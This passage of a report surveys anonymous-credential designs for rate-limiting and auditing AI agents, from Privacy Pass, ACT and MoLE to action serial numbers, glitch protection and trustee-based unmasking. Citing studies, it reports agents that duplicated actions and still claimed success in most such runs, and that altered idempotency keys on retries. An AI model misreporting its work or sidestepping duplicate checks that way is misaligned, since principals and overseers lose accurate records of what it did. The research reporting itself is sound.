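In exchange, the server can respond to a client's behaviour. It can charge little or nothing for an ordinary request and a lot for a suspicious one, so a client that repeatedly does suspicious things runs out of credits quickly. If the server is confident that a request was part of an attack, it can withhold the replacement, leaving the client with nothing to spend. Cloudflare considers the variable charge important because an attack may become apparent only over many requests, which the server cannot link to one another. The hidden balance still reflects the charges for earlier requests.

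A client with too few credits cannot produce the proof, so the server learns only that it did not qualify. A client that tries to reuse a spent credential reveals a serial number already in the server's list. The server refuses the request and can link it to the earlier one, as with a Privacy Pass token.

Copied agents would probably find ACT harder to use than ARC. If two copies hold the same credential, the first to spend it gets the replacement, and the server refuses the second. The second copy cannot continue until the first shares its new credential or the principal obtains another.

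Cloudflare originally expected agents to need both systems. An agent would use ARC once to enter a website and then receive ACT credits for that site. The IETF group has since abandoned ARC, so that plan needs a different first step.

### Why a website can refuse instead of exposing

The 1988 scheme had to expose double-spenders because shops accepted coins before the bank could check them. A web server, like a bank that checks coins online, can look up the serial number before it answers, and it needs only that check to refuse a repeated one.

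Exposing those who exceed the limits would add a risk for honest users and give the server little benefit. The issuer would have to tie an identity to every credential. A crash or a duplicated agent could then reveal that identity, even though the server had already prevented the over-use.

Refusing reused tokens is normally difficult when many verifiers accept the same token, because they have to share a list of used ones. ARC avoids this because each website has its own serial numbers and needs to check only its own records. But ARC doesn't limit a client's total activity across websites, so a credential that allows 100 requests per site allows 100,000 across 1,000 sites.

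A server also has to remember used numbers for long enough. In *MoLE Protocols* (2026), an IETF draft for a system that uses ACT, Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier warn that if a server deletes these numbers too early, it will accept spent tokens again. They divide time into periods so that the server can start a new list in each one. Short periods keep the list small, but fewer clients then share each period, which makes individual clients easier to single out.

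These arguments do not apply to an audit log that collects reports after agents have acted. If two websites each accept a token for sending a bulk email, and the log's keeper compares their records that evening, it is too late to refuse either token. A repeated serial number would show that somebody had broken the rule, but the keeper would need the exposure tag that the web designs leave out to identify who did it.

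### PACT and its two ways of admitting agents

In June 2026 Mozilla described a broader design called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which grew out of a workshop with Cloudflare, Google's Chrome team and others. Many websites now ask visitors to show that they are not bots by giving an email address or turning off their VPN, a service that hides their internet address. Mozilla argues that a website does not need to know who its visitors are, as long as each one stays within a rate limit.

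Such a limit works only if attackers cannot easily get new identities. Apple's version of Privacy Pass therefore ties tokens to genuine Apple devices. Mozilla objects that this would make access to the web depend on a few manufacturers and the software they approve. PACT would accept other things that are hard to obtain in bulk, such as paid subscriptions, phone numbers and accounts in good standing.

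An Anchor is an organisation that can vouch for users in this way. A Moderator manages the limit for a website and is often the website itself. Suppose Alice subscribes to a VPN and visits a news site for the first time.

1. The VPN company, acting as an Anchor, has already given her browser a few single-use tokens called Endorsements.
2. Her browser spends one at the news site's Moderator. It proves that the token came from one of the Anchors the Moderator trusts, without revealing which.
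3. The Moderator gives her a Credential with a starting balance.
4. Whenever she returns, her browser shows the Credential and gets an updated one. The Moderator can increase her access if she behaves well, reduce it if she does something suspicious, or refuse to return a Credential at all.

Mozilla wants the website to learn as little as possible beyond whether the visitor is within the limit. Because the Anchor is hidden, the Moderator cannot give a paying subscriber a higher starting balance than someone with a free account, so it must set everyone's starting balance to suit the weakest Anchor it accepts.

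AI agents could use PACT in two ways. An agent can carry its user's Credentials, so the website treats it like the user, and the user loses access if the agent misbehaves. Or the company that operates the agent can run its own Anchor and vouch for its agents, and each website decides whether to accept that Anchor.

The IETF version of PACT is called Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE). Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) write in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* that a user bears the consequences of an agent's actions while staying anonymous. The Moderator changes the balance in the user's Credential without learning whose it is, so MoLE can penalise a user for what an agent did, as well as how often, without exposing the user.

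However, the penalty affects only that Credential, and a user with more Endorsements can start again. Schlesinger and colleagues give the total as X × E, where X is the number of requests a malicious user can make before losing a Credential and E is the number of Endorsements they hold. For example, a user with five Endorsements and 100 requests from each can make 500 requests. The strictness of the limit therefore depends on whom the Anchors endorse and how often.

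MoLE aims to protect users' privacy even against quantum computers, and work on ARC ended because of that requirement. MoLE is still at an early stage, and its drafts of 6 July 2026 come from engineers at Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, not from an IETF working group. *MoLE Protocols* names ACT as the type of credential that meets all of the architecture's requirements, but leaves open exactly how a website would state the charge for a request.

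### Limits on bots without a record of what they did

*Anonymous Bot Authentication*, a related draft by Rescorla and Barnes (2026), applies anonymous credentials directly to bots, including crawlers that do not act for any individual user. Each bot would register with an organisation that checks it against a published policy, which might require a registered company or a payment of $100. The bot could then prove to any website that it passed, without revealing which registered bot it is.

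The first version, from April 2026, used ARC, and Rescorla and Barnes noted that a bot's uses beyond its limit could be linked. In the revision of 19 July, they replaced ARC with MoLE and ACT. They write that a website can block a bot that exceeds its limit, but neither version identifies the bot.

Both versions also state that the design does not support deny lists or auditing of bots' behaviour. This is deliberate, because if websites could recognise individual bots, a shop could block one that compares prices, an employer could block one that looks for discrimination, and a government site could block one that tracks law enforcement. Rescorla and Barnes accept that this makes some abuse harder to detect, such as a bot trying stolen passwords on many accounts. Two bots that visit different websites could also exceed their limits by using each other's allowances.

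They conclude that anonymous authentication is incompatible with controls that depend on knowing an abuser's identity. That describes their design well but is too strong as a general rule. Electronic cash keeps people anonymous until they exceed a limit, then identifies them. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites an older system, Nymble, that let websites block misbehaving users without learning who they were. Still, neither method would let an auditor review everything one bot had done while keeping the bot unlinkable, because assembling that history requires linking its actions.

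The July revision also identifies a possible flaw in MoLE. Rescorla and Barnes want bots to use one Endorsement at many websites, which is safe only if the Endorsement produces a different serial number at each site. One of MoLE's formulas apparently leaves out the website's identity, so two sites could receive the same number and match it. This would recreate the problem Cloudflare found with ordinary Privacy Pass tokens.

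### One limit for each human

A person with five email accounts might get five Endorsements. World, an identity system that scans people's irises, tries to prevent this by verifying each person only once. Its AgentKit sets one usage limit for each verified person's agents, so ten agents working for the same person should have to share that limit.

According to Porcelli, a person with a World identity shows websites a zero-knowledge proof and a serial number specific to the context. If AgentKit counts uses with one such number per person, a website can recognise every request from that person's agents, including those within the limit. The website would not learn the person's name but would have the kind of pseudonymous history that Finney criticised in 1994. By contrast, ARC and ACT keep permitted uses unlinkable.

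Verifying people does not stop them from lending or selling their allowance. Porcelli notes that users of Idena, another system for proving that someone is human, rented their keys to others. Porcelli's proposal would replace the iris scan with the digital identity wallets that European Union countries must offer their residents. An issuer would check the wallet and give the person a limited number of blind-signed tokens. The person could let a program use some of these tokens, and websites would learn only that a person had vouched for the program.

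### How the designs compare

The table shows each design as of December 2026. The AgentKit entries assume that it counts uses with one serial number for each person in each context.

| Design | Who issues | What it limits | What a site learns | What over-use reveals | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass tokens | An issuer, after a check by a party such as an AI platform | Tokens per user | The token is valid and unused | Which two requests used the same token | Published standard, in wide use |
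| ARC | The website's operator | Uses per site | The client is within its limit | Which two requests used the same counter | Abandoned in July 2026; drafts expired in September |
| ACT | The website's operator | Credits in a hidden balance | The balance covers the charge | Which two requests used the same credential | Draft; MoLE builds on it |
| PACT and MoLE | Anchors issue Endorsements; Moderators issue Credentials | Access per Credential | The visitor meets the Moderator's test | Same as ACT | Early drafts, which expire on 7 January 2027 |
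| Anonymous Bot Authentication | Anchors that vet bots; Moderators | Requests per bot at each Moderator | Which Anchor vetted the bot, unless the bot hides it | Same as ACT | Early draft, which expires on 20 January 2027 |
| AgentKit | World, after an iris scan | Uses per verified human | A person stands behind the agent, and which requests share that person | Nothing beyond what the site could already link | World counts about 18 million verified people |

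## What would count as the same action twice for an AI agent?

An electronic coin has a serial number, so everyone agrees on what it means to spend it twice, but an agent's action has no such number. If Alice's agent posts two reviews of the same kettle, a shop could count them as one action repeated, as two different actions because the wording differs, or as two of the five reviews she may post that month. Under an exposing log, that choice determines who gets identified.

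### A serial number for a review

The 2006 dispenser calculates each serial number from the user's secret seed, the period and a counter. A log of agents' actions would need two more inputs. One is the class of action, such as "post a product review", and the other is its target, such as a particular product. The serial number would then be

S = F_s(class, target, period, counter).

No published design appears to do this for an audit log, but the change is small. ARC, a design for the web that the IETF group abandoned, already includes the website's name in its serial numbers.

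Suppose a shop allows one review per product per month. The class is always the same and the counter is always 0, so only the product and the month vary. In the toy arithmetic used earlier, Alice's seed is 36 and her serial number is g to the power of 1/(36 + x), modulo 101. Here x is 10 times the product number plus the month number, where the kettle is product 1 and the toaster is product 2. The last two columns show what happens if the shop leaves out the product or the month.

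| Review | Product and month | Month only | Product only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle, January | g⁴³ | g⁷¹ | g¹¹ |
| Kettle, February | g⁴⁰ | g⁸ | g¹¹ |
| Toaster, January | g³⁹ | g⁷¹ | g⁹² |
| Toaster, February | g⁵⁴ | g⁸ | g⁹² |

With both inputs, Alice can post all four reviews anonymously, and a number repeats only if she reviews the same product twice in the same month. If the product is left out, her January reviews of the kettle and the toaster share the number g⁷¹, so the log reveals her identity even though both reviews are honest. If the month is left out, she can review each product anonymously only once. If the kettle then breaks in February and she posts a new review to warn people, the log reveals her identity.

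The shop can see which product a review is for and what month it is, so Alice's zero-knowledge proof can show that her serial number belongs to that product and month without revealing her seed. But the proof relies on the shop's product list. If the shop lists one kettle under two product numbers, Alice can review it twice.

### Different words, same effect

Calculating the serial number from the text of the request would avoid the need to define classes and targets, but it would miss repeated actions that are worded differently. The reviews "Great kettle" and "Excellent kettle" would produce unrelated numbers, although they affect the product's rating in the same way. A cheat could avoid detection by changing a word. Agents built on language models may also do so unintentionally, because they often phrase the same request differently on a second attempt.

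Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, measured how much repetition a comparison of requests would catch. They studied agents that write code to operate simulated shopping, email and payment apps. When the code fails halfway, some of its changes have already taken effect, and the agent often makes them again when it retries. Of 143 such failures, 30 led to a harmful recovery. Twenty of these recoveries duplicated something, and the others deleted data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product.

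The 30 harmful recoveries contained 132 harmful changes. Trofimov and Novikov checked how many matched an earlier successful request under three definitions of "the same request". The strict definition compares every detail except login data. The middle one ignores a few optional settings, and the loose one compares only the fields that name the object, the quantity and the amount.

| | Strict | Middle | Loose |
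|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes that match (of 132) | 100 | 104 | 118 |
| Recoveries in which every harmful change matches (of 30) | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Changes the task required that also match | 250 | 254 | 254 |

One model saved the same address repeatedly under new names, and only the loose definition counted those 13 copies as repeats. Because that definition ignores the name and street of an address, it would also count a customer's home and office as the same address.

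Even the strict definition matched 250 changes that the agents needed to make. For example, an agent had to add the same product to a shopping cart again after it had cleared the cart and the shop had rejected an order. These changes occurred in 30 of the test runs, 23 of which involved no harm.

If a service used these definitions to block repeats, a false match would block a legitimate request. In an exposing log, a false match would identify an honest principal, which is much harder to undo. A higher limit, such as five new addresses a month, reduces that risk by letting an honest user add both a home and an office, but it also lets a cheat add up to five addresses without being identified. Coarse classes therefore seem best suited to actions that honest users rarely repeat, such as opening an account or claiming a welcome discount.

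### Whose secret goes into the number?

Two actions produce the same serial number only if they use the same seed, so the log can reveal a repetition only when both actions use the same key. The log's designer must therefore decide who gets a key.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates four things that people call an AI's identity. The model is the trained system, the agent is a model set up with particular instructions and tools, the workload is one running process, and the delegated identity is the authority that a person or organisation gives it. A key for each model would be useless here because millions of agents belonging to different people may run on the same model. The other three correspond roughly to a key for each agent, a key for each instance and a key for each principal. A log could also give one key to each company that deploys agents.

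The table shows which pairs of kettle reviews in the same month would repeat a serial number, assuming that each agent works for one person and that all copies of an agent share its key.

| Who posts the two reviews | Key per instance | Key per agent | Key per company | Key per human principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One instance, twice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two copies of Alice's agent | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
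| Two of Alice's agents, from one company | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two of Alice's agents, from different companies | No | No | No | Yes |
| Alice's agent and Bob's agent, from one company | No | No | Yes | No |

If each instance has its own key, anyone who wants ten reviews can start ten instances. Otsuka and colleagues add that nobody can ensure an instance is unique without tying it to particular hardware, because its weights can run in many places at once. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same threat as a swarm of agents that each have a valid identity. Its framework gives every agent its own key but also ties the agent's actions to a human who has delegated authority to it.

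Giving each agent its own key requires a definition of "the same agent". Arbel and colleagues call this the problem of thick identity, as opposed to thin identity, which only ties an action to a human. An agent may receive a new model, new instructions and new memories over time, and it is unclear when it becomes a different agent.

Under the proposal in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026), an agent can survive a change of model, and if two copies have identical memories, only the one with authority to continue counts as the original's successor. A log could follow this rule by letting the successor keep the key and requiring the other copy to apply for a new one. But if Alice can get a new key whenever she declares an agent to be new, she also gets a new allowance each time. The proposal leaves the treatment of simultaneous copies to a future policy.

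A key per company would expose a company whenever two of its customers used its agents to review the same kettle. A key per company makes more sense when the company itself decides what its agents do, as when a firm runs its own marketing agents.

For the review rule, a key per human principal works best. World tried this kind of limit when it gave away 500 hats through AgentKit. Agents placed the orders, but each verified person could get only one hat, however many agents they had, according to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit*. In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, the engineer gives ticket sales as another case, because agents that can pay on their own could buy up scarce tickets.

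The log can also limit each agent separately and still expose the principal. It would use the principal's seed, with the agent's registration number as another input. Alice's two agents could then each review the kettle once, but if either reviewed it twice, the log would expose Alice. The issuer would have to limit how many agents she could register.

Many organisations are not ready for any of these arrangements. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. If all of a department's agents share a key, they would appear in the log as one user.

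### Repeating an action by accident

An agent can repeat an action that should happen only once. If a request times out, the agent cannot tell from the timeout whether the request failed or whether it succeeded and the reply was lost. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on tasks such as billing customers and announcing software releases, using six simulated services that sometimes failed. The six strongest models usually checked whether a request had taken effect before they tried again. When the request had succeeded but the reply was lost, they duplicated the action in 0.5% of test runs.

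Checking did not help when the first request was still on its way. In 56% of the runs with such a delay, the agent found nothing, sent a second request, and both took effect. When the network delivered a request twice, the models duplicated the action in 74% of runs.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem, because an agent can't distinguish a request that never arrived from one that is merely late. It has to resend a lost request to finish the task, so it also resends a late one. It could know how long to wait only if the delay had a known limit. The agents also reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something, so a principal might first learn of the repetition by reading the log.

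The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the sender attaches to a request. The service acts on each label only once and answers any repeat with the original result. When every service in Li's test accepted these keys, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining cases, the agent either sent its first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". Trofimov and Novikov saw similar behaviour in 17 test runs of one small model. Letting the model label its own requests did not detectably reduce harm, because the model gave new labels to operations it had already carried out.

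An action's serial number works like an idempotency key that the agent cannot change. Alice has only one valid number for a kettle review in January, and the proof prevents her agent from inventing another. This stops a retry from passing as a new action, but in the 2006 scheme the verifier picks a new challenge for each use, so even an innocent retry would expose her.

The agent's software could solve this by saving the complete first request, including the challenge and the tag, and resending it unchanged. Two identical entries reveal nothing, and the shop can discard the second. The software must not ask the model to write the request again, because a new review with an old tag would look like an attempt to use one token for two reviews. Li similarly recommends that the software around the model fix one idempotency key for each intended action.

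Restoring an agent from a saved state creates the same difficulty. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *ACRFence* that restored agents issue slightly different requests, which servers accept as new. A restored agent may also have lost its record of which tokens it has used, so the software should keep that record where a restore does not affect it.

When the limit is higher than one, parallel copies also need to avoid using the same counter value. A coordinating program could hand out the values one at a time, but every copy would have to contact it before acting. Or the principal could divide the values in advance. With a limit of ten, one copy might get 0 to 4 and another 5 to 9. They would not need to communicate, but one copy could run out while the other still had values left. Choosing values at random is much riskier, because even with a limit of 100, ten random choices have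 a 37% chance of including a repeat.

### Glitch protection

Camenisch and colleagues anticipated accidents of this kind in 2006. They considered a sensor that resets and forgets that it has already sent a measurement. Their extension, called glitch protection, forgives up to m reuses in each monitoring interval, such as a year. What the log reveals depends on how many times the user has reused a token:

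- With no reuses, nobody can link any of the user's actions.
- With one to m reuses, the log can link the repeated tokens to one another under a pseudonym, but the user stays anonymous.
- With more than m reuses, the log reveals the user's public key.

Each use carries two tags. The first hides the pseudonym the way an ordinary exposure tag hides the public key, so using one token twice reveals the pseudonym. The second hides the public key behind m + 1 masks. One mask is specific to the token, and all of the user's tokens share the other m during the interval.

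A simplified example with m = 1 shows how this works. Alice's identity is 37, the shared mask is 5 and the token's own mask is 9. For each use, Alice and the verifier jointly choose two random numbers, and the second tag is

37 + 5 × (first number) + 9 × (second number).

If the numbers are 1 and 2, the tag is 60. If Alice reuses the token with the numbers 3 and 1, the tag is 61. The log now has two equations with three unknowns, so every possible identity still fits. A second reuse with the numbers 2 and 4 gives the tag 83. The log then has three equations, and the only solution is 37, 5 and 9.

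The result is the same if the second accident involves a different token. That token adds one unknown mask, but its two uses add two equations, so the log then has four equations and four unknowns.

The extra computation and storage are O(km), where k is the security parameter. Both grow in proportion to m, so forgiving twenty reuses adds about twice as much as forgiving ten. The basic version starts counting again at the end of each interval, so Camenisch and colleagues also describe one that counts reuses over every window of W consecutive periods. Each use then needs a separate pair of tags for every window that contains it, which comes to 60 tags per action with daily periods and a 30-day window.

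For agents, m would be hard to choose because accidental reuses can come in bursts. If ten copies start from the same saved state and each uses the first token, they make nine reuses at once. If m were five a year, this would expose their principal within seconds. Preventing that would require an m of at least nine, but a cheat could deliberately use each allowed reuse to take an extra action. Under the review rule, a cheat could post nine extra reviews a year without being identified.

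The shop could still recognise those reviews by their repeated serial numbers and delete them. Glitch protection would therefore work well for actions that someone can reverse or ignore, such as posting a review or reporting a measurement. It would work less well for emails and payments, because it may be too late to take them back when the log's keeper finds the repeat.

### Signatures that need no counter

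Many of these accidents occur because an agent has to remember which tokens it has used. *k-Anonymous Group Signatures* (Banerjee, Bozhko and Rupp, 2025) presents a scheme in which signers do not have to keep any record between signatures. Group signatures, like ring signatures, hide which member of a group signed a message, and in this scheme members stay anonymous up to a threshold set by k. One intended use is encrypted messaging, where a user would remain anonymous until recipients had reported a certain number of different illegal items from them.

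In earlier schemes that needed no such record, the work of finding an offender grew as n^k, where n is the number of signatures. In the new scheme, it grows as n + k. For a log with a million entries and k = 5, that is about a million steps instead of 10³⁰, ignoring constant factors.

The disadvantage is that signatures from the same principal can now be linked. Copies and restored agents could sign without clashing over a counter, but anyone with access to the log could assemble a history for each unnamed principal, including those who stayed within the limit. An issuer might reduce the harm by creating a new group with new keys every month, which would limit each history to a month.

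Banerjee and colleagues also built an unlinkable version, but the number of tracing steps grows as n²k. The same log would require about five trillion steps, and a log ten times as long would require a hundred times as many. They leave open whether any scheme can combine unlinkable signatures, fast tracing and signers that keep no records.

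## Who would act as the bank, and what would an audit log record?

In the 1988 scheme, one bank knows who its account holders are, signs their coins and compares the coins that shops deposit. A log of agents' actions would need somebody to do each of these three jobs, though different organisations could do them.

Each job can be abused or done badly in a different way. Whoever knows the principals must give each of them only one credential, because a principal with two could act twice as often as the rule allows. Whoever signs credentials could secretly sign extra ones, much as a dishonest bank could print money. Whoever compares the log entries could protect a friend by deleting one of two matching entries.

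Honest principals could stay anonymous even if one organisation did all three jobs. With the 2006 dispenser, the signer never learns the seed that generates a principal's serial numbers, so it cannot match a log entry to a credential. Splitting the jobs mainly makes it harder for the organisations themselves to cheat.

### Four candidates

The table covers four kinds of organisation. A developer makes the AI model. A deploying company, such as a travel agency that offers its customers a booking agent, uses the model in its own business.

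| | Knowing the principals | Signing credentials | Comparing entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows its own customers from billing, but not its rivals' customers | Can limit only its own customers | May recognise its customers' actions, and may want to hide misuse of its product |
| Deploying company | Knows its staff and customers | Would set limits on itself when it is the principal | Has records of its own agents only |
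| Regulator | Could check national identity documents, but would learn who uses agents | Could apply one limit across all companies | Could require websites to report, but could also combine the log with other state records |
| Independent body | Would have to check documents or rely on someone else's check | Could serve many developers | Has little reason to hide a match, but needs funding and a right to receive entries |

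A limit on each person works only if developers share a list of principals, because otherwise Alice could get a separate allowance from each developer. A regulator, or an identity service it licenses, could enrol everyone once and sign their credentials.

An independent body seems the best choice for comparing entries. The comparison requires no secret key, so a regulator or researcher with a copy of the log could repeat it and notice if the body had hidden a match. The EU already designates independent organisations, called notified bodies, to assess some high-risk AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists agentic AI among the technologies these designations can cover. But notified bodies check whether systems meet legal requirements, and do not collect records of everything the systems later do.

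Websites would also need a reason to take part. A shop deposits coins because the bank pays it, but a website earns nothing by sending entries to a log. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) reports that participants at a June 2026 meeting expected merchants to decide which agents may use their sites. If they do, merchants would also decide which issuers' credentials are worth having.

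China has built a system that divides some of these jobs between government agencies. He, Shan and colleagues, who include the system's architect and staff of the institutions that run it, describe it in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026). They expected it to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026.

1. The Ministry of Public Security checks a person's identity once and gives the State Information Center a reference number instead of a name.
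2. The State Information Center links that number to each agent the person registers, and issues the agent a credential.
3. Websites that require accountability check the credential every time the agent calls them, and keep a record.

The ministry knows the person's name but not which agents they have, and the State Information Center knows the agents but not the name. A legal authority can identify the person by compelling both agencies to disclose their records. Privacy in this system depends on keeping those records apart. An over-use log would not need that separation, because even combined records would not connect a permitted action to a name.

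### When the developer runs the model

A developer that runs an agent's model on its own servers can already see what the agent does. The agent's software sends the web pages it has read to the model, which returns the next action, such as submitting a form. If Alice pays by card, the developer can connect those actions to her name. An anonymous credential could hide her from websites, the log's keeper and the regulator, but not from this developer.

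The developer should not keep the log. If an entry records a bulk mailing and only one customer sent one at that time, the developer can identify the sender without any cryptography. Publishing the log would create the same problem, although leaving out the exact time would make matching harder.

A developer can enforce a limit that covers only its own customers by counting their actions. The cryptography is useful when a limit covers several developers' customers, or when an outsider needs to enforce it without learning who the customers are.

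Alice could hide her actions from the developer by running a model on her own computer. The Chinese system assumes a similar arrangement, in which agents run on a device or cloud account that their owner controls, so He and colleagues treat the websites an agent calls as the main observers. Alice could instead pay for a hosted model through a system like zkAPI, so that the payment would not connect her name to her requests.

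### What one entry contains

No published system appears to keep a log like this, so the design below is an extrapolation. It uses the 2006 dispenser and adds the class of action to the serial number. Suppose the rule allows each principal one bulk mailing a day. The mailing service checks the agent's credential, sends the mailing and submits this entry:

| Field | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
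| Action class | Bulk mailing | Shows which limit applies |
| Period | The date | Shows when the limit resets |
| Serial number | A value calculated from the principal's seed, the class and the date | Repeats if the principal exceeds the limit |
| Challenge | A random number from the mailing service | Makes the tags from two uses differ |
| Exposure tag | The principal's public key, hidden by a mask | Reveals the key when combined with a second tag |
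| Proof | A zero-knowledge proof covering the whole entry | Shows that the credential is valid and the other values are correct |
| Encrypted detail (optional) | The text of the mailing, for example | Allows someone to examine the action later |

Someone must also decide which actions create log entries. He et al. call this set of actions the "accountability surface". In their system, recording every call instead of every session makes harm easier to trace, but gives each website a longer history of the agent. An over-use log avoids much of this loss of privacy because its entries are unlinkable, though each one still takes computing time and storage.

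Suppose Alice's agent sends one mailing on Monday and one on Tuesday, and then two copies of the agent each send one on Wednesday. In the earlier toy arithmetic, Alice's secret key is 37, her seed is 36, and we calculate exponents modulo 101. Let x = 50 × label + 10 × class + day, where the label is 0 for the serial number and 1 for the mask, bulk mailing is class 3, and Monday is day 1.

For Monday's serial number, x is 31, so the exponent is 1/(36 + 31), which is 98. The log contains these values:

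| Mailing | Serial number | Challenge | Exposure tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | g⁹⁸ | 4 | g¹² |
| Tuesday | g⁵² | 9 | g⁹¹ |
| Wednesday, first copy | g⁴¹ | 2 | g⁸² |
| Wednesday, second copy | g⁴¹ | 5 | g⁹⁹ |

The log's keeper checks the proofs and looks for repeated serial numbers. Monday's and Tuesday's numbers differ, and nothing shows that the two entries came from the same principal. If the keeper combined the two entries' tags anyway, the calculation would give g⁷⁰, which is not Alice's public key. With numbers of realistic size, the result would almost certainly not be anyone's key.

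Wednesday's entries share a serial number but have different challenges, so the keeper can use the 2006 formula to compute the mask, g⁷³, and then the public key, g³⁷. The keeper sends both entries to the organisation that enrolled the principals, which repeats the calculation and finds g³⁷ next to Alice's name.

Alice's Monday and Tuesday entries stay anonymous even now, because her public key doesn't reveal her seed. The organisation should name her only if both entries pass checks that any outsider can repeat, so that the log's keeper cannot frame her.

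It would be safer for Alice's software to encrypt each detail with a new random key, and keep that key, than to encrypt it with the mask. Using the mask would mean that over-use unlocked the detail automatically, but it would also let the organisation that enrolled the principals identify Alice after a single permitted use. That organisation has all their public keys, so it could divide Monday's tag by each key in turn, take the fourth root, and check whether the result decrypted the detail. Alice's key would give the correct mask, g¹⁹. With a random key, the organisation couldn't run this check, and if the log later exposed Alice, she could use the random key to show what her agent had sent.

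### Anonymity that a trustee can lift

Some designs let one or more trustees identify the person behind any action. *VeilAudit* (2025), a proposal for blockchains, encrypts each user's identity so that only a committee can recover it. An investigator must submit evidence, and the committee votes. If enough members agree, they combine their shares of the decryption key.

In a log of agents' actions, such a committee could identify the principal behind a single fraudulent payment, which is impossible with an over-use log because one entry never reveals a name. But the committee could also identify someone who followed every rule, if enough of its members were dishonest or under pressure.

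The Chinese system relies on its two agencies instead of a committee. He and colleagues acknowledge that the state can compel both and that no technical barrier would stop an improper request. The system does not notify people when an authority identifies them. Each agency may log its own part of the process, but nobody can currently combine the two logs into a complete record of who was identified.

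He and his colleagues concede that a cryptographic committee would resist abuse better, but they expect that in practice the state would appoint its members. They suggest choosing a design based on whether businesses or the state pose the greater threat to principals. They advise against using such a system where courts can't credibly restrain the authority that identifies people, and they decline to judge whether China's courts can.

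### Keeping a record of each unmasking

A trustee is less dangerous if it cannot identify people in secret. *Mutual Accountability Layer* (Daza, Haque and colleagues, 2021) defines a system that holds users accountable for their anonymous actions and the manager accountable for every attempt to identify someone. One party can identify users, and a different party can monitor those attempts. The definition also protects honest users and managers from false accusations. Song and colleagues' anonymous login system also includes this protection for the manager.

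An over-use log could apply this idea to lookups of the name behind an exposed public key. For each lookup, the organisation that enrolled the principals could publish the two entries that justified it, but not the name. Outsiders could then count the lookups and check that each one followed a real repetition.

*Frontdoors, Not Backdoors* (Mishra, Chevalley and colleagues, 2026) proposes stronger controls for national digital identity systems. These systems will let people prove facts such as their age without giving their names, but a dishonest user could sell such proofs online. Under the proposal, every proof would carry an encrypted copy of the user's identity. Because the encryption is randomised, the copies should not reveal that two proofs came from the same person.

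Their process for decrypting an identity divides power among the police, a judicial body and a non-governmental organisation (NGO) that defends digital privacy. Neither the police nor the judicial body can track people at will. If the two collude, the NGO can detect the misuse and block further misuse. In tests of a prototype, encrypting the identity increased the user's computation by 13–16%.

An agent log could store this encrypted identity alongside the exposure tag. The tag would expose principals who exceeded a limit, and the three organisations could identify someone after a single serious act. However, honest principals' anonymity would depend on those organisations as well as on the mathematics. The NGO could block further misuse, but some people might lose their anonymity before it intervened.

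### The case for naming every agent

According to He and colleagues, companies that sell identity systems for agents treat "no anonymous agents" as a basic requirement. These companies register each agent and tie it to a verified person or organisation.

Recording names in the log is most useful during an emergency. If a faulty agent fills a clinic's calendar with false bookings, the clinic needs to reach the agent's operator immediately. A named log would identify the operator from the first booking and show what else the agent had done. An over-use log would identify the operator only after the agent exceeded a limit and someone compared the entries.

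Names also help victims seek compensation. According to He and colleagues, accountability has legal force only if someone can trace a harmful act to a definite legal person. A victim may have a perfect record of what an anonymous agent did and still have nobody to sue. Ramil and colleagues tie each agent to a human partly because they worry that owners will otherwise deny responsibility. Otsuka and colleagues found that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous agents, which makes it harder to know whom to sue even when everyone involved is identified.

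Some participants at the Clifford Chance roundtable called identity a "red herring" because the law already handles similar cases. For example, if a large merchant provides an agent to help customers shop on its site, the merchant is responsible for what the agent does. As a compromise, each log entry could therefore name the company that deployed the agent but hide the customer. A victim could then pursue the company. This would not help when individuals run their own agents.

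Deny lists, which websites use to shut out known offenders, are harder to maintain when agents are anonymous. In the Chinese system, a website can block an agent, but the agent's owner can register another. As a partial remedy, the State Information Center can cancel the credentials of all of a person's agents without learning the person's name, and websites will reject those agents at the next check. The Center may do this only when an authorised government agency formally requests it. According to He and colleagues, the rules do not yet specify which agencies qualify or how a blocked person can appeal.

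The name in an over-use log would not always lead to the person responsible. In the black market that He and colleagues expect, people would sell their verified identities or register agents for someone else.

| | Named log | Log with trustees | Over-use log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can identify a principal from one entry | Anyone who can read the log | The trustees | Nobody |
| Who can identify a principal after over-use | Anyone who can read the log | The trustees, if someone notices the over-use | The log's keeper and whoever enrolled the principal, together |
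| Who can assemble one principal's history | Anyone who can read the log | The trustees | Nobody |
| Main danger | Leaks and routine surveillance | Abuse by the trustees | Harm that involves no over-use |

Named logs make the most sense for actions that can do serious harm the first time, such as large payments or changes to medical records. An over-use log is better suited to posting reviews or sending mailings, because most of the harm there comes from repetition, and a permanent record of names would expose many harmless activities.

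### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, and regulators should assess complex agentic systems as a whole. An ordinary shopping agent would probably fall outside these rules.

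A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires the logs to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it once it is in use. Providers, the companies that put the systems on the market, must keep any logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for companies that deploy the systems. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change these periods.

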